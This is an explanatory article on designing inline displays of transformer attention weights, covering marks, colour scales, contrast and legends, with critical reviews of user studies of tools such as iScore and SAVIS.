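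Changing the size or boldness of words also moves the text around, because most fonts get wider as they get larger or bolder. In an inline display, words would move with every click, sometimes to a different line, just when the reader wants to see how the weights have changed. Underlines, backgrounds and brightness can change without moving the words.

### Bars under the words

People generally judge lengths along a common scale more accurately than shades of colour, so a bar under each word should be the most precise of these marks. Bars also leave the letters untouched, but they are hard to fit into the text.

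If a 50-pixel bar stands for a weight of 1, a weight of 0.64 gives "dog" a 32-pixel bar. But "dog" is only 24 pixels wide at 8 pixels per letter, so its bar runs under the next word. Scaling each bar to the width of its word avoids the overlap but makes the lengths misleading. If a bar as wide as the word stands for a weight of 1, a weight of 0.64 gives "dog" a 15-pixel bar, while 0.20 gives "interpretability" a 26-pixel one.

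Upright bars of equal width avoid both problems. With 12 pixels of space below the line, a weight of 0.64 becomes a bar about 8 pixels high and 0.24 becomes one of about 3. That allows 12 heights in theory, but a reader is unlikely to tell 7 pixels from 8 when the words are on different lines. The text also needs wider line spacing, so less of it fits on the screen. Horizontal bars can also confuse readers, because a bar under half a word looks like an underline under one of its tokens.

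In *Taking Word Clouds Apart*, Felix, Franconeri and Bertini (2017) ran four studies of how to show values on lists of keywords and found that the best design depended strongly on the task. According to Rho's blog post about that work, *Head in the (Word) Clouds, Feet on the Ground*, added graphics such as bars and circles worked best for judging a word's value, while font size and colour intensity worked best for finding words. Readers of an inline display need to do both, but sentences leave much less room for bars than a list does.

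### The marks that medical experts found helpful

The study by Carvallo and colleagues is the most direct comparison of marks for attention weights. Five medical experts each classified 200 research articles by type on Epistemonikos, a database of medical evidence. They used a browser extension that displayed a model's predicted type and the article's abstract. Depending on the condition, the extension showed larger weights as darker backgrounds, darker text or longer bars under the words, or it left the abstract unmarked. After each article, the experts rated from 1 to 5 how helpful the marked words had been.

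Bars got the lowest scores for every type of article. The table gives the averages, with a dash where the paper shows the result only in a chart.

| Type of article | Background colour | Text brightness | Bars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Systematic reviews | 2.58 | – | 1.75 |
| Broad syntheses | 2.32 | 2.12 | 1.57 |
| Randomised trials | – | 2.34 | 1.62 |
| Non-randomised trials | 2.09 | 2.03 | 1.63 |

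The experts gave even the best marks only moderate ratings. They found the model's predicted probability much more useful, rating it above 4 on average for every type of article, whichever marks accompanied it.

The experts also filled in the NASA-TLX, a standard questionnaire about how demanding a task feels. Lower scores are better in every column except performance, which is how well they thought they had done.

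| Marks | Mental demand | Physical demand | Time pressure | Performance | Effort | Frustration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.1 | 25.3 | 44.2 | 61.6 | 49.7 | 27.8 |
| Background colour | 37.2 | 24.4 | 36.5 | 55.3 | 42.4 | 30.3 |
| Text brightness | 49.1 | 35.1 | 49.4 | 50.6 | 54.3 | 43.3 |
| Bars | 48.5 | 35.4 | 52.5 | 59.1 | 56.5 | 49.4 |

Background colour had the lowest scores for demand, time pressure and effort. Plain text had the lowest frustration score and the highest performance score, which Carvallo and colleagues suggest may be because the experts already knew the site without marks. The experts rated text brightness more helpful than bars, but they found it about as demanding and were least satisfied with their own performance when using it.

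These differences are uncertain because only five experts took part. The standard deviations in the workload table range from 11 to 31 points, so the 9-point gap in mental demand between plain text and coloured backgrounds could come from one or two experts. The 1,000 helpfulness ratings are less informative than ratings from 1,000 different people would be, because an expert who dislikes bars will keep rating them low. In a second phase, the experts could choose their favourite display or turn the marks off, but the paper does not report what they chose, so its conclusion about which marks they preferred rests on the helpfulness ratings.

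The results favour a coloured background over bars for skimming abstracts to classify them. But the experts were not asked which of two words had the larger weight, and they could find bars irritating and still read them correctly. They also had little need for exact values, since a rough idea of the important words is enough to recognise a randomised trial. Each word had one fixed weight, averaged over all the heads in the model's last layer, that did not depend on a selected word. The task was therefore quite different from comparing "nurse" with "doctor".

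The bars may also have lacked a reference point. Hinterreiter and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Indicators to Increase the Detection of Linguistic Media Bias*, tested six indicators of biased language with 214 people. Participants first read statements with one indicator, then looked for biased words in new statements without it. Highlighting the biased words improved their performance, and so did a gauge divided into low, medium and high. A plain bar showing the same percentage as the gauge did not reliably help. That bar described a whole statement, so it is only loosely comparable to bars under words. Still, adding a faint outline to show each bar's maximum length would be an easy improvement to test.

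### Students' ratings of four attention displays

Dong, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Interactive Attention Model Explorer for Natural Language Processing Tasks*, asked 61 students to rate four displays of a model that answers questions about a paragraph. One coloured the background of each word, one was a matrix and one drew lines between words. The fourth, the researchers' own design, combined readable text with a strip of coloured rectangles and lines linking the question to the paragraph. Pointing at a question word showed only that word's links. The students gave each display three scores from 1 to 5.

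| Display | Readability | Overview | Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured background | 2.74 | 2.30 | 1.57 |
| Matrix | 2.09 | 3.33 | 1.28 |
| Lines | 3.39 | 2.91 | 2.93 |
| The researchers' design | 3.88 | 4.09 | 3.26 |

"Overview" covered avoiding clutter and finding the relevant words, and "Alignment" covered how well the visual cues reflected the model's judgement. Alignment is hard for a student to tell from looking at a display.

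Coloured backgrounds did poorly with the students, although they did best with the medical experts. The task explains much of this, because the students had to see how words in a question related to words in a paragraph, and a static background colour does not show which question word it belongs to. An inline display solves this by showing the weights of one selected word at a time. The low scores are therefore a good reason to let readers select a word, but only a weak reason to avoid background colour.

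The reported statistics don't match the number of students. For each criterion, the researchers compared their design with the runner-up using a t-test, which checks whether two averages differ by more than chance would explain. The test's degrees of freedom depend on the number of ratings. With 61 ratings per design, there can be at most 61 + 61 − 2 = 120, but the paper reports between 123 and 134. The averages suggest 69 ratings per design, because 268 / 69 gives the reported 3.884 for readability and no set of 61 whole-number ratings has that average. This form of the t-test is also meant for comparing ratings from different groups of people, but every student rated all four designs.

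The discrepancy probably doesn't change the main result. With 61 ratings and the same averages and spreads, the t value for readability would fall from 3.2 to 3.0, so the difference would still be clear. The advantage in alignment was not statistically reliable even in the paper's analysis. But it is unclear whose ratings the table contains. The study also measured impressions right after a demonstration, not whether students could read the weights.

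### Matching the mark to the task

No single mark is best at everything, so the choice depends on what readers will mostly do with the display.

| Task | Mark | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Finding the few words with large weights | Background colour, up to a medium tint | Lower contrast, and more colour on longer words |
| Reading closely and checking weights now and then | Coloured underline in a few clear shades | Similar shades are hard to tell apart on a thin line |
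| Comparing two weights precisely | Upright bars of equal width | Needs wide line spacing, and bars were unpopular with the medical experts |
| Showing weights without colour | Underlines of equal length and varying thickness | Only about four levels |
| Showing which word is selected | Border | Confusing if borders also mark something else |

A display can also combine two marks. Coloured underlines could show the weights across the whole passage, and pointing at a word could show its exact weight as a number. In *Uncertain Pointer*, text labels led to fewer errors than colour, size or opacity. Numbers on every word would make the passage unreadable, but a reader comparing "nurse" with "doctor" needs only two.

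Neither Carvallo and colleagues nor Dong and colleagues tested underlines whose colour shows the weight. Dong and colleagues' design uses coloured underlines, but only to mark the correct answer and the model's answer. The case for using them to show weights comes from studies of ordinary reading, where coloured underlines interfere little with the text. A simple direct test would show readers two underlined words with known weights and ask which word has the larger weight, varying the word lengths and the difference in shade.

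## Turning weights into visible differences

The scale is the rule that turns a weight into the strength of a mark, such as how dark an underline is. The same weights can make "nurse" look twice as dark as "doctor" on one scale and almost equally dark on another.

A longer version of the earlier sentence is "The doctor asked the nurse a question about the new patient in room 4. She". If each word, the number and the full stop are one token each, it has 16 tokens. With "She" selected, one head gives a weight of 0.60 to the opening "The", 0.16 to "nurse", 0.08 to "doctor", 0.04 to "patient" and 0.01 to each of the other 12 tokens. These weights are invented, but the first token often gets this much, whatever the passage is about.

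### One row of weights on four scales

In this table, a strength of 0 means no mark and 1 means the darkest mark.

| Attended word | Weight | Linear | Square root | Logarithmic | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The (first token) | 0.60 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| nurse | 0.16 | 0.27 | 0.52 | 0.73 | 0.94 |
| doctor | 0.08 | 0.13 | 0.37 | 0.63 | 0.88 |
| patient | 0.04 | 0.07 | 0.26 | 0.53 | 0.81 |
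| Each other token | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.13 | 0.33 | 0.41 |

The formulas, for a weight w, are:

- linear: w / 0.60, where 0.60 is the largest weight
- square root: √(w / 0.60)
- logarithmic, from 0.001 to 1: (log₁₀ w + 3) / 3
- rank: (17 − r) / 16, where r is the word's place in order of weight, and the 12 tied tokens share the average place, 10.5

The linear scale keeps the proportions between weights, so it is the best scale for judging how much more attention one word gets than another. "Nurse" has twice the weight of "doctor" and is shown at twice the strength. However, one large weight uses up most of the range. Matplotlib's *Colormap normalizations*, part of the manual for a Python plotting library, shows a broad hump and a narrow spike about 50 times as high, and only the spike is visible on a linear colour scale. Thin underlines make the problem worse because they probably allow only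 about four clear shades. If each shade covers a quarter of the range, "doctor", "patient" and the 12 minor tokens all get the palest one.

On a square-root scale, a word with four times the weight gets twice the strength. "Nurse" now gets the third shade, "doctor" and "patient" the second, and the minor tokens the palest. This scale helps a reader find the few words that stand out from the background, but it understates large differences. "The" has almost four times the weight of "nurse" but looks less than twice as dark. The square root is a power-law scale, and Matplotlib's *Colormap Normalization* advises telling viewers about such scales because they are less familiar than linear and logarithmic ones.

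On the logarithmic scale, doubling a weight always adds 0.10 to the strength. "Nurse" has twice the weight of "doctor", and "doctor" has twice the weight of "patient", so the two differences in strength are equal. Differences in strength are also proportional to differences in the head's match scores, because the difference between the natural logarithms of two weights in the same row equals the difference between their scores. The score for "nurse" is therefore 0.69 higher than the score for "doctor".

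But small weights look much too important on this scale. A token with 1% of the attention gets a third of the full strength, and 12 such tokens colour most of the passage. With four shades, "nurse", "doctor" and "patient" all get the same one. Zero has no logarithm, so the scale also needs an arbitrary lower end. Doubling a weight adds 0.15 to its strength if the scale starts at 0.01, but less than 0.08 if it starts at 0.0001.

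Shading words by rank shows only their order. The weight on "nurse" could fall from 0.16 to 0.081 without changing any word's shade. If a head spread its attention almost evenly, with weights between 0.062 and 0.063, the passage would still run from very dark to very pale. A related method, histogram equalisation, uses every colour equally often. A PyViz tutorial on plotting large datasets recommends it for maps of point density, where a linear scale gave its top colour to a single pixel. Sparse areas of such a map are also of interest, but most words in an attention display have tiny weights, and giving them half of the colours mainly adds clutter. Rank is useful for listing the top five words but not for comparing amounts.

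### Leaving out the first token

A simpler remedy is to keep the linear scale but exclude the first token from it. The largest remaining weight is 0.16, so "nurse" gets a strength of 1, "doctor" 0.50, "patient" 0.25 and each minor token 0.06. The proportions are correct and the differences are easy to see. According to the HeadVis code repository, Luger and colleagues similarly skip the first token, both as a selected word and as an attended word, when they look for the largest weights.

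The darkest mark now stands for only 16% of the attention, but a reader could easily take it to mean that "nurse" dominates. A short note beside the passage, such as "first token: 0.60, not coloured", would prevent this.

A display that hides BERT's markers might rescale the remaining weights to sum to 1. This would not change these colours, because the program divides every weight by the largest one. It would change the numbers, so it is better to keep the original weights for the labels.

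Another option is to cap large values instead of removing them, but the usual rules for this may not work. Captum, Meta's library for explaining model outputs, has an image function that treats the top values as outliers. By default, it shows the largest values that together make up 2% of the total at full strength, and scales the rest relative to the smallest of them. With thousands of pixels, this caps a few extreme points. With the 16 weights above, it changes nothing, because the first token alone holds 60% of the total. The setting would have to be 60% before "nurse" reached full strength. A cap at a chosen weight, such as 0.20, is easier to understand.

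### Why marks fade in longer passages

On a fixed scale from 0 to 1, marks get paler as the passage gets longer, because the same total weight is divided among more tokens. A head that attends equally to every token gives each one a weight of 0.05 in a 20-token passage and about 0.0014 in a 700-token passage. If weight sets the opacity of the underline, the marks in the longer passage are invisible, because an ordinary screen has 256 levels each of red, green and blue, and an opacity of 0.0014 changes each by less than half a level.

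A word that gets ten times its equal share would have a weight of 0.50 in the short passage but only 0.014 in the long one. To make the two comparable, a display can show each weight as a multiple of equal attention. The program multiplies the weight by the number of tokens that the selected word can draw on:

| Attended word | Weight | Multiple, all 16 tokens | Multiple, without the first token |
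|---|---|---|---|
| The (first token) | 0.60 | 9.6 | – |
| nurse | 0.16 | 2.6 | 6.0 |
| doctor | 0.08 | 1.3 | 3.0 |
| patient | 0.04 | 0.6 | 1.5 |
| Each other token | 0.01 | 0.2 | 0.4 |

For the last column, the program removes "The" and divides the remaining weight of 0.40 equally among 15 tokens, which gives 0.027 each. "Patient" is below equal attention in one column and above it in the other, so a display needs a label saying which version it uses.

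One of iScore's users told Coscia and colleagues of "a consistent noise in the attention" and asked what was significant above it. Multiples partly answer this, since they show which words get more than an equal share. But the largest possible multiple is the number of available tokens, so in a left-to-right model the third token can never give any word more than 3. Multiples also change with position even when a head's behaviour doesn't. A head that always gives half its attention to the previous word has a multiple of 10 at the 20th token and 350 at the 700th. The plain weight is still the right number for showing what share of attention a word gets.

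### Fixed and reset scales

The linear and square-root scales in the first table are reset scales, which always give the darkest mark to the largest weight in the current row. Each click therefore changes what the shades mean as well as the weights. On a fixed scale, each shade represents the same weight across selected words, heads or passages.

Resetting works well while the reader looks at one selected word. It becomes misleading when the reader clicks on another word, or switches heads, and compares the new shade with the old one. Suppose a second head gives "nurse" 0.24 and "doctor" 0.30, and both scales leave out the first token:

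| | Weight on "nurse" | Largest displayed weight | Strength, reset | Strength, fixed from 0 to 0.30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First head | 0.16 | 0.16 | 1.00 | 0.53 |
| Second head | 0.24 | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

The weight on "nurse" is 1.5 times as large in the second head as in the first, but the reset scale makes the word paler there, so a reader would conclude that the second head attends to it less.

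Resetting the scale for each row can also hide a change completely. The main result of the "Ivory Coast" experiment was that the weight on "a" fell from 0.87 to 0.08. If 0.08 was still the largest weight in its row, resetting the scale would have given "a" the same dark mark before and after.

For a fixed scale, the designer has to choose where it ends. In a left-to-right model, ending it at the largest weight in the whole matrix always means ending it at 1, because the first token can attend only to itself. The sample code for comparing prompts in mlxterp's *Attention Visualization Guide* draws a separate matrix for each of three prompts without setting a shared range, so Matplotlib fits the colours to each matrix separately. All three scales still end at 1, because each matrix includes the first token's row. If someone removed that row to improve the contrast, the scales would end at different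 values without warning. Setting the range explicitly avoids this.

A fixed scale that ends at 1 leaves most words nearly blank. A more useful scale ends at a typical large weight for the head, such as 0.30, with the darkest shade labeled "0.30 or more". Weights above that limit look the same, so the reader needs the exact values to compare them.

Other controls can change what a shade means. *Interactive Prompt Debugging with Sequence Salience* (Tenney, Mullins and colleagues, 2024) presents a Google tool that colours a prompt by saliency scores, calculated from how sensitive the output is to each token. Users can group tokens into words, sentences or paragraphs, and the tool adds up the scores and adjusts the colour scale to match. They can also change the colour intensity, either to pick out the top segments or to increase the contrast when the scores are spread out. Both features help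 with reading a single passage, but two screenshots with different settings are not comparable.

The tool can also show two versions of a prompt side by side. When Tenney and colleagues removed calculation notes from a maths prompt, the colour, which had been spread evenly over the earlier answers, became concentrated on the numbers in the calculation. Readers can see this change even if each side has its own colour scale, but they need a shared scale to tell whether a given number has a higher score on one side than on the other.

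A sensible default for an inline display would be a linear scale that leaves out the first token and resets for each selected word. A button could let readers lock the current scale before they switch to another word or head.

### Default scales in existing tools

Captum's function for text uses a fixed linear scale from −1 to 1, because saliency scores can be negative. It sets the lightness of a green background to 100 minus 50 times the score, rounding the product down to a whole number. With the example weights, "The" gets a lightness of 70%, "nurse" 92%, "doctor" 96% and "patient" 98%. The other tokens get 100%, which is white. Any weight below 0.02 is invisible, so a head that spreads its attention evenly over more than 50 tokens would leave the whole text white. Anyone using this function for attention weights should rescale them first.

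DIANNA, another open-source library for explaining models, also uses a range from −1 to 1 by default, with colours from blue through white to red. Attention weights are never negative, so the blue half is never used. The range and the colours need to change together. Changing only the range, to run from 0 to 1, would be worse than keeping the default, because white would then stand for 0.5 and words with no attention would turn bright blue.

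An older viewer for transformer attention, *babi_attention.js*, sets the opacity of its lines in two ways. When the user points at a token, each line's opacity equals its attention weight. In the overview, the viewer divides the weight by the number of heads switched on. With eight heads on, a weight of 0.16 has an opacity of 0.02, and switching off seven of them makes the same line eight times as opaque. The division keeps overlapping lines from turning into a solid block, but it prevents readers from comparing line strengths between two selections of heads.

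### Colour and contrast

Equal steps in a computer's colour numbers often do not look equal. In the colour system that Captum uses, pure yellow and pure blue both have a lightness of 50%, although yellow looks far lighter. An uneven series of colours distorts the chosen scale, stretching some differences and shrinking others. The mlxterp guide suggests a colour series called viridis for gradients that look even. Viridis gives dark purple to low values and bright yellow to high ones, but a yellow underline on a white page has a contrast of only about 1.3:1, so the largest weights would be the hardest to see unless the series is reversed.

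Contrast matters more for a thin line than for a background. The Web Content Accessibility Guidelines, the usual web accessibility standard, set a minimum contrast of 3:1 between a meaningful graphic and the colours next to it. Captum's strongest green reaches 1.8:1 against white, which is fine behind black text but too low for an underline. A black line needs an opacity of about 0.42 to reach 3:1, and a purple one needs more. On the square-root scale above, a black line under "nurse" would pass, but lines under "doctor" and "patient" would fail. A display can avoid this by starting its palest shade at 3:1 and drawing no line below a stated weight. The shades are then closer together, which is another reason to use only three or four.

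Colour blindness matters most when a display shows the *difference* between two heads or two passages, since differences can be negative and need two colours. About one man in twelve has difficulty telling some reds and greens apart, so blue and orange are safer here than Captum's red and green. Captum's reds are also paler than its greens, with a lightness of 60% for a score of −1 and 50% for a score of 1. A second colour can also separate the two directions of attention. *HeadVis, plus NLA Contributions and more SAEs* (Lin and Chanin, 2026) describes a version of HeadVis for 37 models that draws orange lines for the attention a token gives and grey lines for the attention it receives.

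### Zero and missing weights

On a scale from transparent to purple, like the one Coscia and colleagues use in iScore, a tiny weight produces an invisible underline. iScore also draws no underline for words outside the model's window, so the two cases look the same. DIANNA has a similar problem on a white page, because words with a score of zero get a white background and words without a score get none.

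Coscia and colleagues coloured exact zeros bright red to make them stand out. This helps with finding errors but is less useful for reading, because the words with the least attention get the most striking marks. A weight that the computer has rounded down to zero would turn red, while one slightly above zero would stay invisible.

Exact zeros should be more prominent in displays of models that replace softmax with a function such as entmax, which can give a word a weight of exactly zero. *Positional Encodings × Sparse Attention*, an interactive demonstration of such models, has a separate "Dead entry" label in its legend, alongside low, medium and high. For ordinary softmax models, it would probably be enough to put a faint dotted grey line under unavailable words and no line under words with tiny weights.

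### Legends and exact values

A legend should give numerical weights, not just "low" and "high". Captum's text legend has three boxes labelled "Negative", "Neutral" and "Positive", so a reader cannot tell whether a pale green means 0.1 or 0.3. Numbers matter even more when the scale isn't linear. If the square-root scale above is divided into four equal bands of strength, the bands end at weights of about 0.04, 0.15, 0.34 and 0.60, whereas a reader who assumed a linear scale would expect 0.15, 0.30, 0.45 and 0.60.

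The legend also has to match the colours on the page. DIANNA always draws a colour bar, but the bar ignores the transparency setting. At 50% transparency, "nurse" (weight 0.16) would match the bar's colour for 0.08, the weight of "doctor". To draw a correct legend, the program has to keep the weights and the scale. According to the documentation of Datashader, a library for plotting large datasets, a plotting library that receives only the finished colours cannot work out which value each colour stands for.

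Even a good legend gives only a rough value, so iScore and mlxterp show the exact weight when the user points at a token or cell. A full label for the example might be "nurse: 0.16, 2.6 times equal attention, 2nd of 16". Two significant digits are better than whole percentages, because 0.0014 and 0.0041 would both round to 0%. On touch screens, a tap should open the same label. Readers should also be able to pin two labels at once, so that they don't have to remember the first weight while looking up the second.

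## Selecting words in a long passage: the iScore tool

In a passage of several pages, two words a reader wants to compare may not fit on the same screen. The reader may also not know which words are worth comparing. The Token Attention view in iScore adds charts around the underlined text to help with both problems.

Coscia and colleagues built iScore with engineers who train models to grade students' summaries. The models are part of iTELL, a system that turns ordinary texts into interactive online textbooks. At the end of a section, the student writes a summary and two models score it. The Content model grades it on criteria such as the main idea and details, and the Wording model on criteria such as whether the student paraphrased or copied. Both models process the summary together with the textbook section, so their input is much longer than the summary.

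### 26 million weights

Coscia and colleagues give the example of a five-paragraph source and a one-paragraph summary, which together have about 500 words, or 700 tokens. Their models have 12 layers with 12 heads each, and Longformer's sliding window limits an ordinary token to about 256 others:

700 × 256 × 12 × 12 ≈ 26 million weights

Without the window, there would be about 70 million attention weights. Texts in iTELL regularly exceed 4,000 tokens, and at the model's limit of 4,096 tokens there are about 151 million weights even with the window.

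The underlines show one row of weights at a time. This example has 700 × 12 × 12 = 100,800 rows, one for each combination of selected token, layer and head. Looking at each row for one second would take 28 hours. The other parts of the view mainly help the user decide which rows to look at.

### Using the Token Attention view

Suppose an engineer is checking a summary of an article about sunbathing and vitamin D and wants to know whether "cancer" in the summary attends more to "sunbathing" or to "vitamin" in the article.

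The engineer starts with two heat maps, which are grids of coloured cells. In both, each row is a token near the selected one, and a darker cell means a larger weight from the selected token. The columns are the 12 layers in one map and the 12 heads in the other. A slider under each map picks a column, and moving one slider updates the other map. If the engineer picks layer 2, for example, the head map shows the 12 heads of that layer. Together the maps show 23 of the 144 combinations of layer and head, whereas the underlines show one. The engineer can see whether "sunbathing" gets a large weight in most heads of a layer or only in the selected head.

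The layer map needs more care because it follows one head number through all the layers, and the numbering of heads is arbitrary. Head 5 in layer 2 has no special connection to head 5 in layer 3, so a row that is dark in layers 2 and 7 and pale in between doesn't show attention fading and coming back. A map of the largest weight in each layer would be more useful for choosing a layer to look at.

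Next, the engineer selects "cancer" by clicking on it in the text or by dragging a third slider, which moves through the tokens in order. Clicking is quicker when the engineer already knows which word to select, but dragging makes it easier to see how the pattern changes from one selected word to the next.

Above this slider is a strip with a thin line for each token, coloured by its weight. The strip covers the whole input, so it can show a large weight in a paragraph that is off the screen. It has no room for words, so the engineer has to point at a line to see which token it stands for. If the strip is 1,000 pixels wide and the input has 4,096 tokens, about four tokens share each pixel, which can show only one value. The largest weight is the safest choice because an average could hide a single important word. It would also be useful if pointing at the strip highlighted the matching text,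 as it does in a similar plot of each token's attention to itself in AttViz, the tool by Škrlj and colleagues.

Finally, the engineer compares the underlines in the text and points at "sunbathing" and "vitamin" to see their exact weights. The heat maps, strip and underlines use the same linear colour scale, so a dark line in the strip matches an equally dark underline in the text. A gold outline marks the global tokens, which the window does not limit. If neither "sunbathing" nor "vitamin" is underlined, both may be outside the window, in which case the engineer can't answer the question from that layer.

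### A case study with a retrained model

Three engineers used iScore for a month. One, who knew language processing but was fairly new to deep learning, examined the Content model. In the final layers, he saw that the underlines were dark only near the selected word and faded with distance. He had expected words in the source to attend to the entire summary. Other summaries and the Wording model showed the same pattern.

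He then dragged the token slider and watched the window move through the text. This made it obvious to him that only the classification token, a marker at the start of the input that the model uses to calculate the score, had global attention. He retrained the model with global attention on the whole summary, and the share of the variation in the human raters' scores that the model's scores account for (r²) rose from 0.79 to 0.82.

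The fading and the window are separate effects. A window would cut the underlines off suddenly at its edge. Underlines that fade well inside that edge come from heads that give more weight to nearby words, which also happens in models without a window. The fading made the engineer suspicious, but he used the slider to find the setting he could change.

That setting did restrict the model's attention. *Formative Feedback on Student-Authored Summaries in Intelligent Textbooks Using Large Language Models* (Morris, Crossley and colleagues, 2024) describes the retrained models and their data, in which summaries averaged 75 words and sources 309. Those lengths are roughly 105 and 430 tokens at the ratio in Coscia and colleagues' example. With Longformer's default window of 512 tokens, a word in the middle of an average summary could attend directly to slightly less than half of the source. Information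 from the rest could still reach it through later layers or the classification token. The display could therefore show only that most summary words had no direct access to the rest of the source, not that the model made no use of it.

#### How much the retraining helped

The gain of 0.03 is small and uncertain. Morris and colleagues report the 0.82 for 702 test summaries, which gives a margin of error of about 0.02 in either direction, and probably more because the summaries cover only 15 sources. Testing both versions on the same summaries would make the comparison more precise, but Coscia and colleagues report no statistical test and only one result for each version.

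When Morris and colleagues retrained the model with global attention extended to the summary, they also shortened the window from 512 tokens to 256 to save computing power. The shorter window may have reduced accuracy. If so, global attention helped by more than 0.03. A third version, with global attention on the summary and the 512-token window, would have separated the two effects.

Other training decisions had larger effects. When Morris and colleagues first trained Longformer on 93,484 unlabelled student summaries, r² for content fell from 0.82 to 0.72. On 113 new summaries of an economics textbook, the best model's content scores correlated with the human scores at 0.70, an r² of only 0.49. The human raters also agreed with each other less on these summaries, which limits how well any model could do. There is no matching result for the earlier model, so it is unclear whether global attention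 helps with new material.

#### Did the display make the difference?

The engineer told Coscia and colleagues that he "gained an important insight using iScore that changed the model." Morris and colleagues, three of whom also worked on iScore, instead attribute the change to their expectation that global attention on the summary would help, because the summary matters most to its own score. Both accounts may be true, but someone could have had the same idea for the second reason alone, without looking at any weights.

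The engineer could also have found the setting in the configuration. Longformer, the model by Beltagy and colleagues, lets users specify global attention with a list of ones and zeros called `global_attention_mask`. The library documentation explains what the mask does and gives the usual choice for each task. He could have read that page in a few minutes, but he didn't know that this setting was a problem. The display helped by showing him a pattern that contradicted his expectations, whereas a configuration file is useful mainly to someone who already knows what to look for.

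The study had no comparison group, so it can't show how large this advantage is. A simple experiment would give some engineers the display and others the configuration and documentation, then count how many in each group notice the restricted attention. The three evaluators had helped design iScore and already knew what its parts meant, so I expect newcomers to need more help. The evaluators also had reasons to want the tool to succeed, which makes their complaints more informative than their praise.

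The display also helps users check the mask setting after a change. LEAR Lab's *Content Model*, the public download page for the retrained model, tells users to set the mask themselves, with a one for each token up to the end of the summary and a zero for each source token. Anyone who forgets runs the model with a setting it was not trained for. The mistake would be easy to see in iScore, because only one token would have a gold outline instead of the whole summary.

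Comparing the underlines from before and after the retraining is harder. A summary word that could attend to about 500 tokens can now attend to the whole input, so its marks may get paler in a long text. The library also now returns the word's weights in a separate output for global tokens. A program that used iScore's colours but read only the usual output would get zeros for that word and underline the text in bright red.

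### What the engineers found hard

One engineer disliked scanning across layers and heads. Even with the heat maps, to see all 144 combinations for one selected word, the user has to step through 12 positions of the layer slider and remember what the earlier ones showed. The engineers also found it difficult to explain the patterns they found in particular heads.

A smaller chart could replace most of this scanning when the user wants to compare two words. If the user pinned "sunbathing" and "vitamin", the program could draw a grid of 12 layers by 12 heads and colour each cell by which of the two words gets the larger weight from "cancer". The user would then see whether most other heads give the larger weight to the same word as the head on display.

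The engineer who complained of constant noise in the attention also had trouble knowing what to look at. Another engineer noticed that punctuation marks always had dark underlines in the final layers. He had not expected this and wondered whether it mattered for teaching. All three considered iScore's other main view the most useful for building trust in the models. That view changes the summary and measures the effect on its score.

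Several engineers asked for statistical tests, and Coscia and colleagues suggest two, including a chi-squared test for comparing the weights of different models. That test needs counts, such as the number of people who gave each answer, but attention weights are shares. Multiplying the shares by 1,000 instead of 100 to make them look like counts would make the same difference appear far more significant.

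The other suggestion is to flag outliers using the interquartile range, the spread of the middle half of the values. A common rule flags any value more than 1.5 times this range above the upper quartile. For the 16 weights from "She" in the earlier example, the rule flags "The", "nurse" and "doctor". With another standard way of calculating quartiles, it also flags "patient". This could help users find a row's large weights, but it would flag the first token in almost every text, which is part of the noise they wanted to remove.

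### SAVIS compares sentences instead of words

Seo, Yoo and colleagues (2025), in *A Sentence-Level Visualization of Attention in Large Language Models*, deal with long passages by reducing all the weights between two sentences to one number. Their tool, SAVIS, calculates this number in three steps:

1. For each pair of tokens, it takes the largest weight across the layers.
2. For each pair of sentences, it takes the largest of these values across all pairs of tokens, separately for each head.
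3. It takes the largest result across the heads.

The result is the largest single weight between the two sentences anywhere in the model. (The paper's formula also multiplies by the value vector, which would give a list of numbers instead of a weight, so this is probably a notation error.) Seo and colleagues chose the maximum because an average can hide a strong signal from one head.

SAVIS draws a dot for each pair of sentences, with a stronger colour for a higher score. Pointing at a dot shows the two sentences and their score. For a Wikipedia article with 2,233 tokens in 50 sentences, showing pairs of sentences instead of pairs of tokens reduces the matrix from about 5 million cells to 2,500. The user can then open the token weights for one pair of sentences as a matrix or in BertViz.

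#### What the maximum hides

The score does not show which words produced it. In the earlier example, the weights from "She" are 0.60 to the opening "The", 0.16 to "nurse" and 0.08 to "doctor". If this is the only head, the score between the two sentences is 0.60. Swapping the weights for "nurse" and "doctor" would reverse the answer to the reader's question, but the score would still be 0.60. The score also doesn't identify the layer or head that produced it, so the user doesn't know where to find the underlying weight.

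High scores can come from position alone. A head that attends almost entirely to the previous token gives a weight close to 1 from the first token of a sentence to the last token of the previous sentence, so neighbouring sentences get a high score whatever their content. In one of Seo and colleagues' examples, the sentence "The answer is 1." has a score of 1.00000 with the sentence before it, which contains the model's reasoning. They conclude that the reasoning affected the answer, which may well be true, but a previous-token head would give the same score either way.

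Longer sentences also have more chances of a high score. Gemma 7B, the Google model in the study, has 28 layers of 16 heads, or 448 heads. Two sentences of 10 tokens have 100 token pairs and 44,800 weights between them, while two sentences of 30 tokens have 403,200 weights. Suppose each weight independently had a 1 in 100,000 chance of exceeding 0.5. The two short sentences would then have a 36% chance of scoring above 0.5, and the two long ones 98%.

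#### The user study

Seo and colleagues tested SAVIS with 20 people. Gemma 7B had rated 100 public comments on a US environmental law and 230 Amazon reviews on four qualities, including trust and satisfaction. Participants had 60 minutes for each set to find errors in the ratings and improve the prompt. The initial ratings were 77.5% accurate for the comments and 82.5% accurate for the reviews.

| | SAVIS | BertViz | SAVIS and BertViz | Dodrio | No display |
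|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errors found, comments | 7.2 | 5.3 | 8.8 | 6.9 | 1.5 |
| Errors found, reviews | 7.8 | 6.1 | 9.0 | 7.4 | 1.8 |
| Minutes to find an error, comments | 7.9 | 11.5 | 8.3 | 8.8 | 46.3 |
| Minutes to find an error, reviews | 7.4 | 11.6 | 7.5 | 8.3 | 42.9 |
| Prompt revisions, comments | 2.3 | 3.5 | 2.4 | 2.5 | 4.4 |
| Prompt revisions, reviews | 3.4 | 4.3 | 3.3 | 3.4 | 5.3 |
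| Final accuracy, comments | 88.50% | 86.25% | 91.75% | 87.75% | 83.13% |
| Final accuracy, reviews | 84.95% | 83.70% | 87.72% | 84.46% | 83.10% |

Participants found far more errors with any of the displays than without one, but the differences between displays were smaller. SAVIS beat BertViz by 2.25 percentage points on the comments and 1.25 on the reviews, or about two comments and three reviews. Its lead over Dodrio was even smaller. Using SAVIS and BertViz together gave the best results, which suggests that people benefit from both an overview of the sentences and a view of the words.

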